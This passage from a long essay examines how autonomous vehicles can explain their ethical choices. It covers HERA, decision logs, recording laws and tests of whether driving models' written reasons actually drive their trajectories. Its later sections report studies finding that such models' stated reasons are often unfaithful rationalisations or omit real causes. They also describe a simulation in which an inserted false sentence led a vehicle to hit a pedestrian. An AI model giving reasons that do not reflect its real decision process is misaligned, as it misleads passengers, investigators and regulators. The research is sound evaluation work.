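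> The vehicle moved out rather than braking in its lane because people were near the kerb and the oncoming lane was empty. In precedent A, the panel gave those two factors together more weight than a solid line. There was no other reason in the scene to stay in the lane.

This covers the choice between leaving the lane and staying in it. A stop would be harder to explain by precedent, because precedents A and B don't cover speed. If the vehicle braked with an oncoming car nearby, a complete explanation would cite both precedent B, for staying in the lane, and the rule or default that selected the brakes. Crediting the panel with the whole choice would be a rationalisation, because the panel decided only that the vehicle should stay in the lane.

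### HERA and the reasons behind a verdict

HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents") is a software library that checks the same action against several moral principles. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes its input as a causal agency model, which lists the available actions, their possible consequences, equations that determine which consequences follow, the intended consequences of each action, and a number for how good or bad each item is. Each principle is a logical formula. HERA works out the consequences of an action and checks whether the formula is true. If it is, the principle permits the action.

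One of their examples is a care robot that tells an elderly man it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. The lie gives him a false belief, worth −1, which motivates him to exercise and so become healthy, worth +5. The utilitarian principle permits the lie because lying has the highest total value. The principle of double effect, which allows harm as a side effect but not as a means, forbids it because the false belief is what brings about his health. The Pareto principle rejects an option only if another improves on it without making anything worse. It permits both lying and not lying, since each avoids something bad that the other brings about.

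Lindner and colleagues built HERA into a robot called IMMANUEL. They argue that a plan acceptable under several principles may be acceptable to more people, and that a robot whose principles conflict can hesitate and ask a human. Unlike a care robot, a vehicle two seconds from the pedestrians has no time to ask, but its designers could use the same method to find such conflicts before it drives.

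A verdict alone does not explain itself, and the formula behind it soon becomes too long to read out. Lindner and Möllney, in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, added a way to pick out the parts that matter:

1. Write the principle as a formula about this particular situation, and use a logic solver to find every combination of facts that makes it true.
2. Discard impossible combinations, such as an outcome that is both good and bad.
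3. Remove facts from each remaining combination until removing another would no longer guarantee the verdict. Those that hold in the actual situation are sufficient reasons.
4. Repeat the search for the opposite verdict. Negating the smallest combinations that would produce it gives the necessary reasons.

In one example, a trolley will kill one person unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it towards another. The do-no-harm principle forbids an action that causes a bad consequence. The full formula for leaving the lever alone has eight basic statements, covering whether each person's death or survival is bad and whether the bystander causes it. One sufficient reason is that leaving the lever alone causes neither the first person's death nor the second's survival. Only the first of these facts is necessary by itself, because the first person's death is bad and the principle would forbid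 causing it. The short explanation is therefore that inaction did not cause the first person's death.

The explanation depends on which options engineers model as refraining, which never causes anything in these models. A planner that computes every trajectory has no obvious equivalent of refraining. Suppose one person stands in each lane and the vehicle cannot stop. If engineers label staying in lane as refraining, the principle permits it and forbids swerving. If they model both as actions, the principle forbids both. HERA would extract correct reasons in each case, but those reasons would not include the engineers' choice of label.

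Lindner and Bentzen's Kantian version can report a finer distinction. On one reading, an action uses a person as a means if an event that affects that person helps bring about the goal. The action is wrong if the goal does not also benefit that person. In Paulo and Kirchmair's example of the runaway car, this reading forbids sacrificing the passenger, because the fatal impact saves the five pedestrians. It allows diverting danger towards a smaller group, because their deaths contribute nothing to the rescue. On the second reading, everyone directly affected counts as used, and both acts are wrong. The formal model makes the reason for each verdict explicit, but its designer must choose between the readings.

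According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a more practical limit on HERA's use in traffic is that people have to build its causal models in advance, and the agent cannot revise them in a new environment. Every fact in the models is also either true or false, so they have no natural way to represent a 0.001 chance that somebody steps into the road.

Length is also a problem for principles learned from cases, which may consist of several alternative conditions, any one of which can rank one action above another. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) turns these conditions, and the duties each action satisfies or violates, into arguments for and against actions. The resulting explanation can give the condition that decided the ranking instead of the whole principle.

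### Questions about an alternative plan

HERA originally judged single acts. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, extended the approach to whole plans. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, used it to answer contrastive questions, which ask why a plan contains one action rather than another. The user asks such a question and selects a moral principle. The software turns the question into a constraint that a new plan must contain the user's alternative and satisfy the principle. The planner looks for such a plan and drops the principle if it finds none. The software then extracts the reasons for the verdict on each plan and combines them into a comparison. The user can then ask again with another action or principle.

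*Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version of the system, which produces very short answers. For a robot that lies to motivate its owner, the explanation is that the original plan is impermissible because lying is bad, while the alternative is permissible because begging is not bad.

The user selects the principle by which the software judges a vehicle's plan, so the software can apply the do-no-harm principle even if the planner minimised delay without taking harm into account. The 2020 paper proposes running the system as a wrapper around an existing planner, which is convenient but makes it easy to overlook that the two may use different principles. The software's answer is a sound assessment of the plan, but it explains why the planner chose that plan only if the selected principle also guided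 the planner.

One of the 2022 examples shows how easily an explanation can mix two moral standards. A railway controller asks why the system left a lever alone, letting five people die instead of one. After switching to utilitarianism, the controller learns that leaving the lever is permissible under the do-no-harm principle and that pulling it is permissible under utilitarianism. Both statements are true, but they omit the fact the controller most needs, which is that utilitarianism forbids leaving the lever alone.

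Krarup and colleagues tested whether people can learn a robot's principle from such explanations. They recruited 300 people online and analysed 245 responses. Each participant read the robot's judgement of the trolley problem, based on one of three principles, with or without a sentence about the alternative, and then predicted how the robot would judge the footbridge case. Compared with the other groups, those who had read the utilitarian explanation expected the robot to approve more of pushing the man. The robot had approved of pulling the lever in both the deontological and utilitarian explanations, so the participants must have used the stated reasons and not just the verdict.

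Mentioning the alternative made no statistically significant difference. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may make the comparison themselves. That seems plausible when the choice is between two well-known options, but a passenger who has just felt the car brake may not know that it could have moved out instead.

The study supports the idea that a stated principle helps people predict what a robot will do, but it does not measure whether the robot actually used that principle. Participants would have made the same predictions if the robot had used another procedure, so a convincing rationalisation would have scored just as well.

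### Agents that log their reasons

The computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher start from an agent that chooses in steps a person can read. The agent has goals, a library of plans, and beliefs about its surroundings. Each plan has a trigger, conditions that the agent must believe to be true, and a series of actions. In work published in 2016 with Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster, they added a ranking of ethical principles. When no acceptable plan is available, the agent selects one that violates only the less serious principles. Programmers can then use formal verification to check that the agent always follows the ranking, given its beliefs.

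*The "Why did you do that?" Button*, a later paper in the same line of work, uses a log of the agent's run to answer questions. The log records each new belief, adopted goal, selected plan and executed action in order. To explain an action, the software searches backwards through the log for the plan that contained it, then reports the goal and beliefs that led to that plan. The user can then ask about any of those beliefs or goals, and continue until the explanation reaches a sensor reading or a goal that the programmer supplied.

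In the pavement scene, the log might contain four entries. First, the perception system detects that somebody has turned towards the road. Second, the agent adopts the goal of avoiding a collision. Third, it finds two suitable plans: braking, which violates traffic flow, and moving out, which violates lane keeping. Fourth, it selects braking because lane keeping ranks higher. The last two entries explain why the vehicle braked, and the first explains why it adopted the goal.

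A log that the agent writes as each step occurs is closer to an explanation than a separate assessment of the finished plan, because each recorded step leads to the next. In the Austin school-bus incident, an investigator could have used such a log to trace the vehicle's false belief about the signals to the remote assistant's answer, then gone straight to the assistant's screen and instructions.

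The log can leave out steps that affect what the vehicle does. If the agent only selects "brake" or "move out" and passes the request to a conventional planner, a cost function that the log does not cover still sets the speed, timing and exact path. If a neural network wrongly reports an empty lane, the log contains that report but not the cause of the error.

### Recording standards and legal duties

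Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots and autonomous systems should carry an ethical black box, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor data, actions and relevant internal states so that an investigator could find out why a robot did something. A later draft standard for social robots includes control decisions in the record. To show which mode decided, the box would need to record the grounds described above, since an entry such as "decision: brake" is compatible with all three.

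The IEEE, an engineering body that publishes technical standards, has a broader standard, 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems. It sets separate scales, from 0 to 5, for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. On the users' scale, level 3 requires a function that briefly explains what the system just did, and level 4 adds answers about what it would do in a hypothetical situation. The higher levels for investigators cover decisions as well as inputs and outputs. The standard is voluntary. It does not define modes of deliberation, so a developer could meet it by giving a fairly general reason.

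Binding rules concentrate on what happened.

| Rule | What the vehicle or company must record or report |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping with a driver on board | When the system switches on or off, requests a takeover, begins an emergency or minimum-risk manoeuvre, or detects a collision |
| EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles (2022) | Similar events, and requests to or instructions from a remote operator |
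| German Road Traffic Act, section 1g | Position, speed, acceleration, software status and outside commands, among other data, around events such as accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves |
| US federal rules | Motion and braking data in a standard format if a car has a crash recorder, and company reports of certain crashes |
| California vehicle code | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision |

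The records these duties require would not show which mode decided. Several of the duties would not apply to the pavement scene, where nobody gets hurt. Regulation 157 covers roads closed to pedestrians, and it counts braking as an emergency manoeuvre only above 5 m/s² unless a collision is imminent. The American rules apply mainly to crashes. German law comes closest, because an unplanned swerve triggers storage. If the vehicle moved out, the data would show how far and how fast it moved, along with the software version. If it braked instead, storage would depend on whether the stop counted as a conflict. Either way, the stored data would not include the lane threshold or the weight that determined the choice.

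The EU's AI Act does little to fill this gap. It requires many high-risk systems to keep logs, but vehicles mostly fall under separate approval law, and legislators need only take the logging requirements into account when they revise that law. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government impose duties to collect and share information, and creates inspectors to investigate incidents without assigning blame. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, which leaves time for the detailed regulations to cover the grounds for a vehicle's decisions. The UN's draft regulation on automated driving systems, scheduled for a vote in June 2026, relies heavily on a safety case, the manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe. A safety case could show an approval authority how the planner works in general, but not which part of a mixed planner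 governed a particular choice.

These rules could also require a vehicle that logs an emergency manoeuvre to record a code for the mode, the rule, cost term or precedent that decided the manoeuvre, and the best trajectory it rejected. Manufacturers will object that weights and thresholds are trade secrets, but that is a better reason to limit who can read the full record than to avoid keeping one.

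### Passengers, investigators and regulators

Alaieri (2018), in *Ethics in Social Autonomous Robots*, argues that people can trust a robot's ethical decisions only if somebody can explain them, and that explaining them requires a transparent mechanism. His framework distinguishes the people who legislate for, create, deploy and use robots, because they want transparency for different reasons. People who ask about a vehicle's choices also have different reasons for wanting transparency.

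A passenger who feels the brakes wants a short answer within seconds, such as "Stopped for people close to the road. Leaving the lane was not permitted." Costs of 0.2725 and 1 would not help then. The answer may leave things out, but it must not replace the real reason with a more flattering one. If the vehicle stopped because its planner missed a deadline, "stopped as a precaution" conceals the fault. Pedestrians have an equal interest in the answer but no screen to read it on, so they need a way to request it from the operator later.

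Someone investigating a single event needs the complete record, including discarded detections, rejected trajectories, the time each step took and messages from remote staff. A contrastive explanation, meaning an account of why the vehicle took one action rather than another, is a good place to start. The investigator has to be able to choose the alternative action, because after a crash the manufacturer might prefer to compare what the vehicle did with something worse. The investigator may want to know why the vehicle had not slowed down 60 metres earlier, which requires records from before the emergency.

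A regulator learns more from patterns across a fleet than from single explanations. Suppose a company describes its vehicles as rule-following, but one emergency stop in five in its records came from a default after a missed deadline. Each stop might be defensible, but the description would be wrong for a fifth of them. A regulator also needs to see every change in priorities, weights, thresholds and precedents. If a software update raises the lane threshold from 0.5 to 1 metre, thousands of vehicles will start moving out in situations where they used to brake. The explanation given to a passenger might never mention that change, and an investigator would notice it only if one of those vehicles crashed.

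## Testing whether the stated mode is the true one

A decision record can identify the deciding rule, cost or precedent only if the software contains one. When the software does, an investigator can apply the but-for test by rerunning the stored scene without that item and checking whether the choice changes.

A learned driving system may contain nothing that a tester could remove, because none of its billions of trained parameters has to correspond to a rule about lanes or a weight on injuries. Many of these systems still produce written reasons for their actions. One might write that it is slowing because people are near the kerb, and then slow down, when the real cause was that the vehicle had already been slowing for two seconds. The text would match the manoeuvre, so to find out whether they are connected, a tester has to change one and measure the effect on the other.

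### How a driving model writes a reason and plans a path

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes in camera images, the vehicle's recent motion and often a navigation instruction, and produces text and a trajectory. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes this as two steps. The model generates reasoning text *c* from the inputs *x* with probability *p*(*c* | *x*), then generates a trajectory *a* with probability *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*). The second step also uses *x*, so the model can plan from the images and recent motion and ignore its own text.

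Designs differ in how they connect the written reasoning to the trajectory. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with tokens that each stand for a small physical movement. In Nvidia's Alpamayo models, a language model writes one sentence, and a separate component gradually turns random noise into a trajectory while drawing on the language model's internal state. ORION answers three rounds of questions about the scene, but its planner receives a single compressed token instead of the words. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) computes the whole trajectory in parallel to save time. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some models derive text and trajectory from the same visual features, so the text may explain an action it did not influence.

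Developers first train such models on recorded drives paired with written reasons, which may not be the driver's own. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, gave GPT-4.1 the facts of about 50,000 scenes along with the path the human driver then took, and had it explain that path. A model trained on these texts learns to imitate justifications written with knowledge of the outcome.

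A second stage, reinforcement learning, can reward agreement between text and trajectory. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) rewards good reasoning, consistency between reasoning and action, and an accurate trajectory. *CAR-VLA* (2026) trains a model to classify each scene and respond in a matching style, such as "Fast Intuition", which needs no written reasoning. If the model chooses the wrong category, it loses its reasoning reward, but its driving reward does not change. The model can therefore receive both rewards for a correct label and a good trajectory even if the two are unconnected.

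Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, trained a critic called Pinocchio to check five links between the scene, the written reasoning and the trajectory, and used its scores as a training reward. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, all five links held in 61.4 per cent of outputs, against 43.4 per cent after training for trajectory accuracy alone. Google's Gemini supplied both the critic's training labels and the final scores, which may inflate the result. Foutter and colleagues also prove that even perfect consistency would not show that the written reasoning determines the decision, because a model that plans by another route and writes matching text would pass the same checks.

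### Changing the written reason

The most direct test is to replace the model's text before it plans its trajectory. Song and colleagues did this with a model they had trained, inserting an incompatible decision from a different scene. Its planning score, out of 100, fell only from 92.56 to 92.39 when they compared plans with recorded drives, and from 92.38 to 92.17 when the simulated vehicle followed its plans. But another of their models scored 92.92 on the first measure without any images. When they instead withheld the vehicle's speed, past positions and navigation goal, the score fell to 54.56. The models were mostly extrapolating from recent motion. This is strong evidence that the text had little influence on the plans, but it also means that planning three seconds ahead in these scenes requires little reasoning.

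Results are more mixed for finished models that other teams have released. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested ORION and two Alpamayo models in the CARLA driving simulator. As a control, they first removed each model's own text and put it back unchanged, which made no difference to the trajectory. They then took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. The planned distance over three seconds fell in 81.9 per cent of planning steps, by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect, so the shorter distance does not show that ORION was acting on the reasons in the text.

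Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, a false mention of a pedestrian shortened the planned distance over two seconds by 0.35 metres, while an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. Repeating a false mention of a car throughout the drive reduced the distance the vehicle had travelled after about six seconds by 20 metres.

Manalu and colleagues compared four models and subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, since a network may react to any change of wording. The table gives the average extra shift of the trajectory in metres, and the last column gives the shift when they blanked the cameras.

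| Model and test data | Text deleted | Decision taken from another scene | Decision rewritten to a different one | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

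AutoVLA and ORION depend more on having some text than on what it means. Alpamayo 1.5 depends more on the meaning, and the released version of Alpamayo-R1, which lacks the reinforcement learning stage, falls in between. Manalu and colleagues call the link weak because even the largest effect is only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That standard is severe, because a nudge to the left and a nudge to the right may end only a metre or two apart. A shift of 0.64 metres could therefore be a good part of what the new text required. It would be better to compare the shift with how far the trajectory would have moved if the model had obeyed the edited sentence.

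One result contradicts these findings. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 several incompatible rationales, and its trajectory stayed the same even when they hid some of its other inputs. They tested only one scene, whereas Nguyen and colleagues used hundreds of planning steps and Manalu and colleagues used 349 recorded events. The larger tests deserve more weight, but nobody has explained the discrepancy.

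Nguyen and colleagues also tested a scene similar to the pavement one. They placed a pedestrian near the kerb, where Alpamayo 1.5 normally stopped every time, and inserted a false statement that the road was clear and an instruction to accelerate. The vehicle hit the pedestrian in all four trials. It also hit a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four trials, but the text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. CARLA's artificial images probably weakened the model's vision, so the text may have less effect on real roads. Still, the result shows a trade-off, because text that affects what the vehicle does is a better explanation of its behaviour but can kill somebody if it is false.

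### Changing what the model sees or is told

If a model's text gives a cyclist as the reason for slowing, removing the cyclist from the image should change both the text and the speed. Manalu and colleagues tested this by removing 425 objects that appeared as reasons in the text from three of the models. The new text consistently omitted the removed object, but the new trajectory did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new text. They give examples of this mismatch but do not report how often it occurred.

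AutoVLA's ordinary trajectories ended on the side its text had announced in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM, and Alpamayo 1.5's did so in only 71 of 155. Yet AutoVLA is the model whose trajectory depends little on the content of its text. Its text and trajectory probably agree because both follow from the same inputs, so an observer who checked only for agreement would wrongly trust AutoVLA's text more than Alpamayo 1.5's.

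The figure for Alpamayo 1.5 may understate how often its trajectories match its text, because a vehicle that nudges left while following a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) judged the model's trajectories by hand instead. Of 150 texts, they rejected 50 as unreliable, mostly because the text misdescribed the scene. Among the other 100, the trajectory matched the text in 74. Seven of the 26 mismatched trajectories were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. An automatic check detected mismatches better when it measured the path against the lane instead of using raw coordinates. Such a check could help a vehicle detect that something is wrong, but a match would not prove that the text caused the trajectory.

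Adding a danger is a harder test than removing one. Foutter and colleagues edited fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their own model gave an appropriate reason and a matching manoeuvre in 7.6 per cent of cases, and Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 4.6 per cent. That is about five scenes against three, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. The low scores matter more than the gap between the two models, although none of the models had trained on edited images.

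Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways movement in the vehicle's reported history, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, and the planned manoeuvre reversed as well. In every case they inspected, the model's written reasons still supported the original direction. The trajectory followed the reported movement data, but the reasons described what the cameras showed and did not mention that data.

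Researchers can also ask about hypothetical changes to a scene. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models what would happen if, for example, a green light had been red. They separated objects that affect the vehicle now from irrelevant ones and from "dormant" ones that could soon affect it, such as a pedestrian beside a crossing. The people in the pavement scene are dormant, and the models answered questions about dormant objects correctly only 48.5 per cent of the time on average. Across the models, accuracy on all the questions was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of ordinary trajectories (*r* = −0.1). When the prompt changed the facts, many trajectories either did not change or swerved wildly. Software, not human drivers, produced the correct trajectories for these hypothetical situations, so the exact errors are uncertain. Even so, a vehicle's answer about what it would do in a hypothetical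 case, which the fourth level of the IEEE's transparency scale for users requires, is poor evidence of what it would actually do.

These studies look at turns, obstacles and signals, but do not check whether a driving model leaves out a morally embarrassing reason, such as a preference for its own passengers. Language models in general can leave out factors that influence their answers. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by Miles Turpin and others in which cues shifted answers by up to 36 per cent, though the written reasoning never mentioned them.

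### An intervention test on the pavement scene

Because the three modes are defined by the different grounds they rely on, we can test which one a planner uses without its written reasons. Changing the grounds for one mode should change the choices of a planner that uses that mode, but not those of planners that use the other two.

This test uses the pavement scene with a solid centre line and a visibly empty oncoming lane. The rule-follower keeps the usual ranking, tolerates a collision probability of up to 0.02, and may cross a broken line but not a solid one. The weigher uses weights of 1, 1, 0.01 and 0.01 and counts every metre outside the lane, whether the line is solid or broken. The case-based reasoner uses the invented precedents A and B, and stays in its lane at the same speed when neither binds it. The predictions below follow from these definitions, not from an experiment.

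| Change | Rule-follower | Weigher | Case-based reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid line becomes broken, with somebody certain to enter the road | **Brakes, then moves out** | Brakes both times | Moves out both times |
| Chance that somebody enters regardless rises from 0.001 to 0.01 | Holds speed both times | **Holds speed, then brakes** | Moves out both times |
| Precedent A deleted | Holds speed both times | Holds speed both times | **Moves out, then holds speed in lane** |

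The first change, to the lane line, has to be made in a scenario where someone is certain to step into the road. Otherwise the rule-following vehicle has no reason to leave its lane and holds its speed whether the line is solid or broken. When someone is certain to step out, the vehicle can avoid a collision only by braking hard or leaving its lane. It has to brake if the line is solid, but if the line is broken it can move out, which is better for traffic flow and comfort.

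In the second row, the expected cost of holding speed rises from 0.225 to 2.25. The expected cost of an emergency stop stays at 0.2725 because stopping avoids the collision. A chance of 0.01 is within the rule-follower's tolerance.

A single response can mislead, because a rule-follower that tolerated a chance of only 0.005 would also switch to braking in the second row. The tester should therefore raise the chance in small steps to find the switching point, then make a needless stop worse and test again. If a needless stop is twice as bad, perhaps because passengers are standing, the weigher's switching point doubles from about 0.0012 to 0.0024. The rule-follower still switches at whatever chance it tolerates.

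Published methods could supply parts of this test. Image editing, which Manalu and colleagues and Foutter and colleagues use, could turn a solid line into a broken one. The edited image must still show the oncoming lane, because authorities tend to paint solid lines where overtaking is dangerous, and a system that weighs outcomes might treat the line as evidence of risk. The probability is harder to change. Testers can enter a number into an explicit planner, but with a network that takes only images they have to add a cue, such as a person turning towards the road, without knowing what probability the network assigns to it. Deleting a precedent is easy in a system like DiLu, which looks up stored experiences, but if a network has absorbed its examples in training, developers would have to retrain it without them.

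Replacing the text, rather than altering the scene, tests whether the stated reason affects the trajectory. A tester could leave the solid line in the image and change only the model's sentence about it. If the vehicle then moves out, the sentence affects the trajectory. If it moves out only when the line itself is changed, the line matters but the sentence does not. Both tests need the controls from the published studies: a paraphrase, the model's own text reinserted unchanged, and the same random seed in each run.

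### What behaviour cannot reveal

Observation cannot distinguish two modes of reasoning when they recommend the same trajectory. A vehicle that follows rules and one that weighs consequences both brake when someone is certain to cross a solid-line road, and for a fixed set of options a designer can choose weights that reproduce any strict ranking. Only scenes in which the modes predict different behavior can help tell them apart, and these may be rare in ordinary traffic. A fleet could drive for months without anyone noticing one.

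Mixed designs are harder to classify with the table. A planner that treats solid lines as a constraint and weighs everything else would respond to both the first and the second change. If it also falls back on braking when it runs out of time, its responses could vary with processor load. A vehicle that fits no column may therefore be using several modes, and the tester would need to vary two things at once to find out when each mode takes over.

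Results from simulation may also fail to carry over to real roads. Five people rated the object-removal method of Manalu and colleagues at 4.61 out of 5 for realism and quality, but a network may pick up traces of editing that people miss. Foutter and colleagues tested plans without letting the vehicle carry them out, so their results don't show how other road users would react. Repeating some of the changes on a closed track, with real paint and a dummy at the kerb, would show whether the vehicle responds as it did in simulation.

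### Whether a learned driver has a mode at all

A sceptic can object that there is no true mode to test for. An end-to-end network performs much the same multiplications and additions whatever is on the road, and it has no identifiable point at which it checks a rule, compares two totals or consults a case. The question of which mode produced a manoeuvre would then have no answer, and any answer the manufacturer gave would be invented afterwards.

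People can still ascribe a mode of reasoning from stable patterns of response. Suppose that in thousands of varied scenes a network crosses broken lines to avoid people, brakes beside solid lines, and ignores small changes in the odds. The description "it follows a lane rule" then lets us predict what the network will do in the next scene and which changes would alter its behaviour. This description is more than a rationalisation because the tests could have proved it wrong. It also passes the but-for test, since the vehicle no longer brakes when the solid line is removed.

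The reply works, but it establishes less than a manufacturer might want. Foutter and colleagues distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which observers can assess from a model's outputs, from mechanistic faithfulness, which concerns the computation that produced them. A stable pattern shows that the line affected the output, but not how. It also supports predictions only for scenes like those in the test, and current models are not especially stable. When a pedestrian stood near the kerb, Alpamayo 1.5 followed a false sentence saying the road was clear, but it did not follow the same sentence when a car blocked the lane.

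A manufacturer could honestly report that its vehicle behaved as if it were following a rule in 970 of 1,000 test scenes, and describe the other 30, but that result would not show that a rule determined any particular manoeuvre on the road. The manufacturer would also have to repeat the tests after retraining the network, because retraining can change the pattern even if nobody edits a rule.
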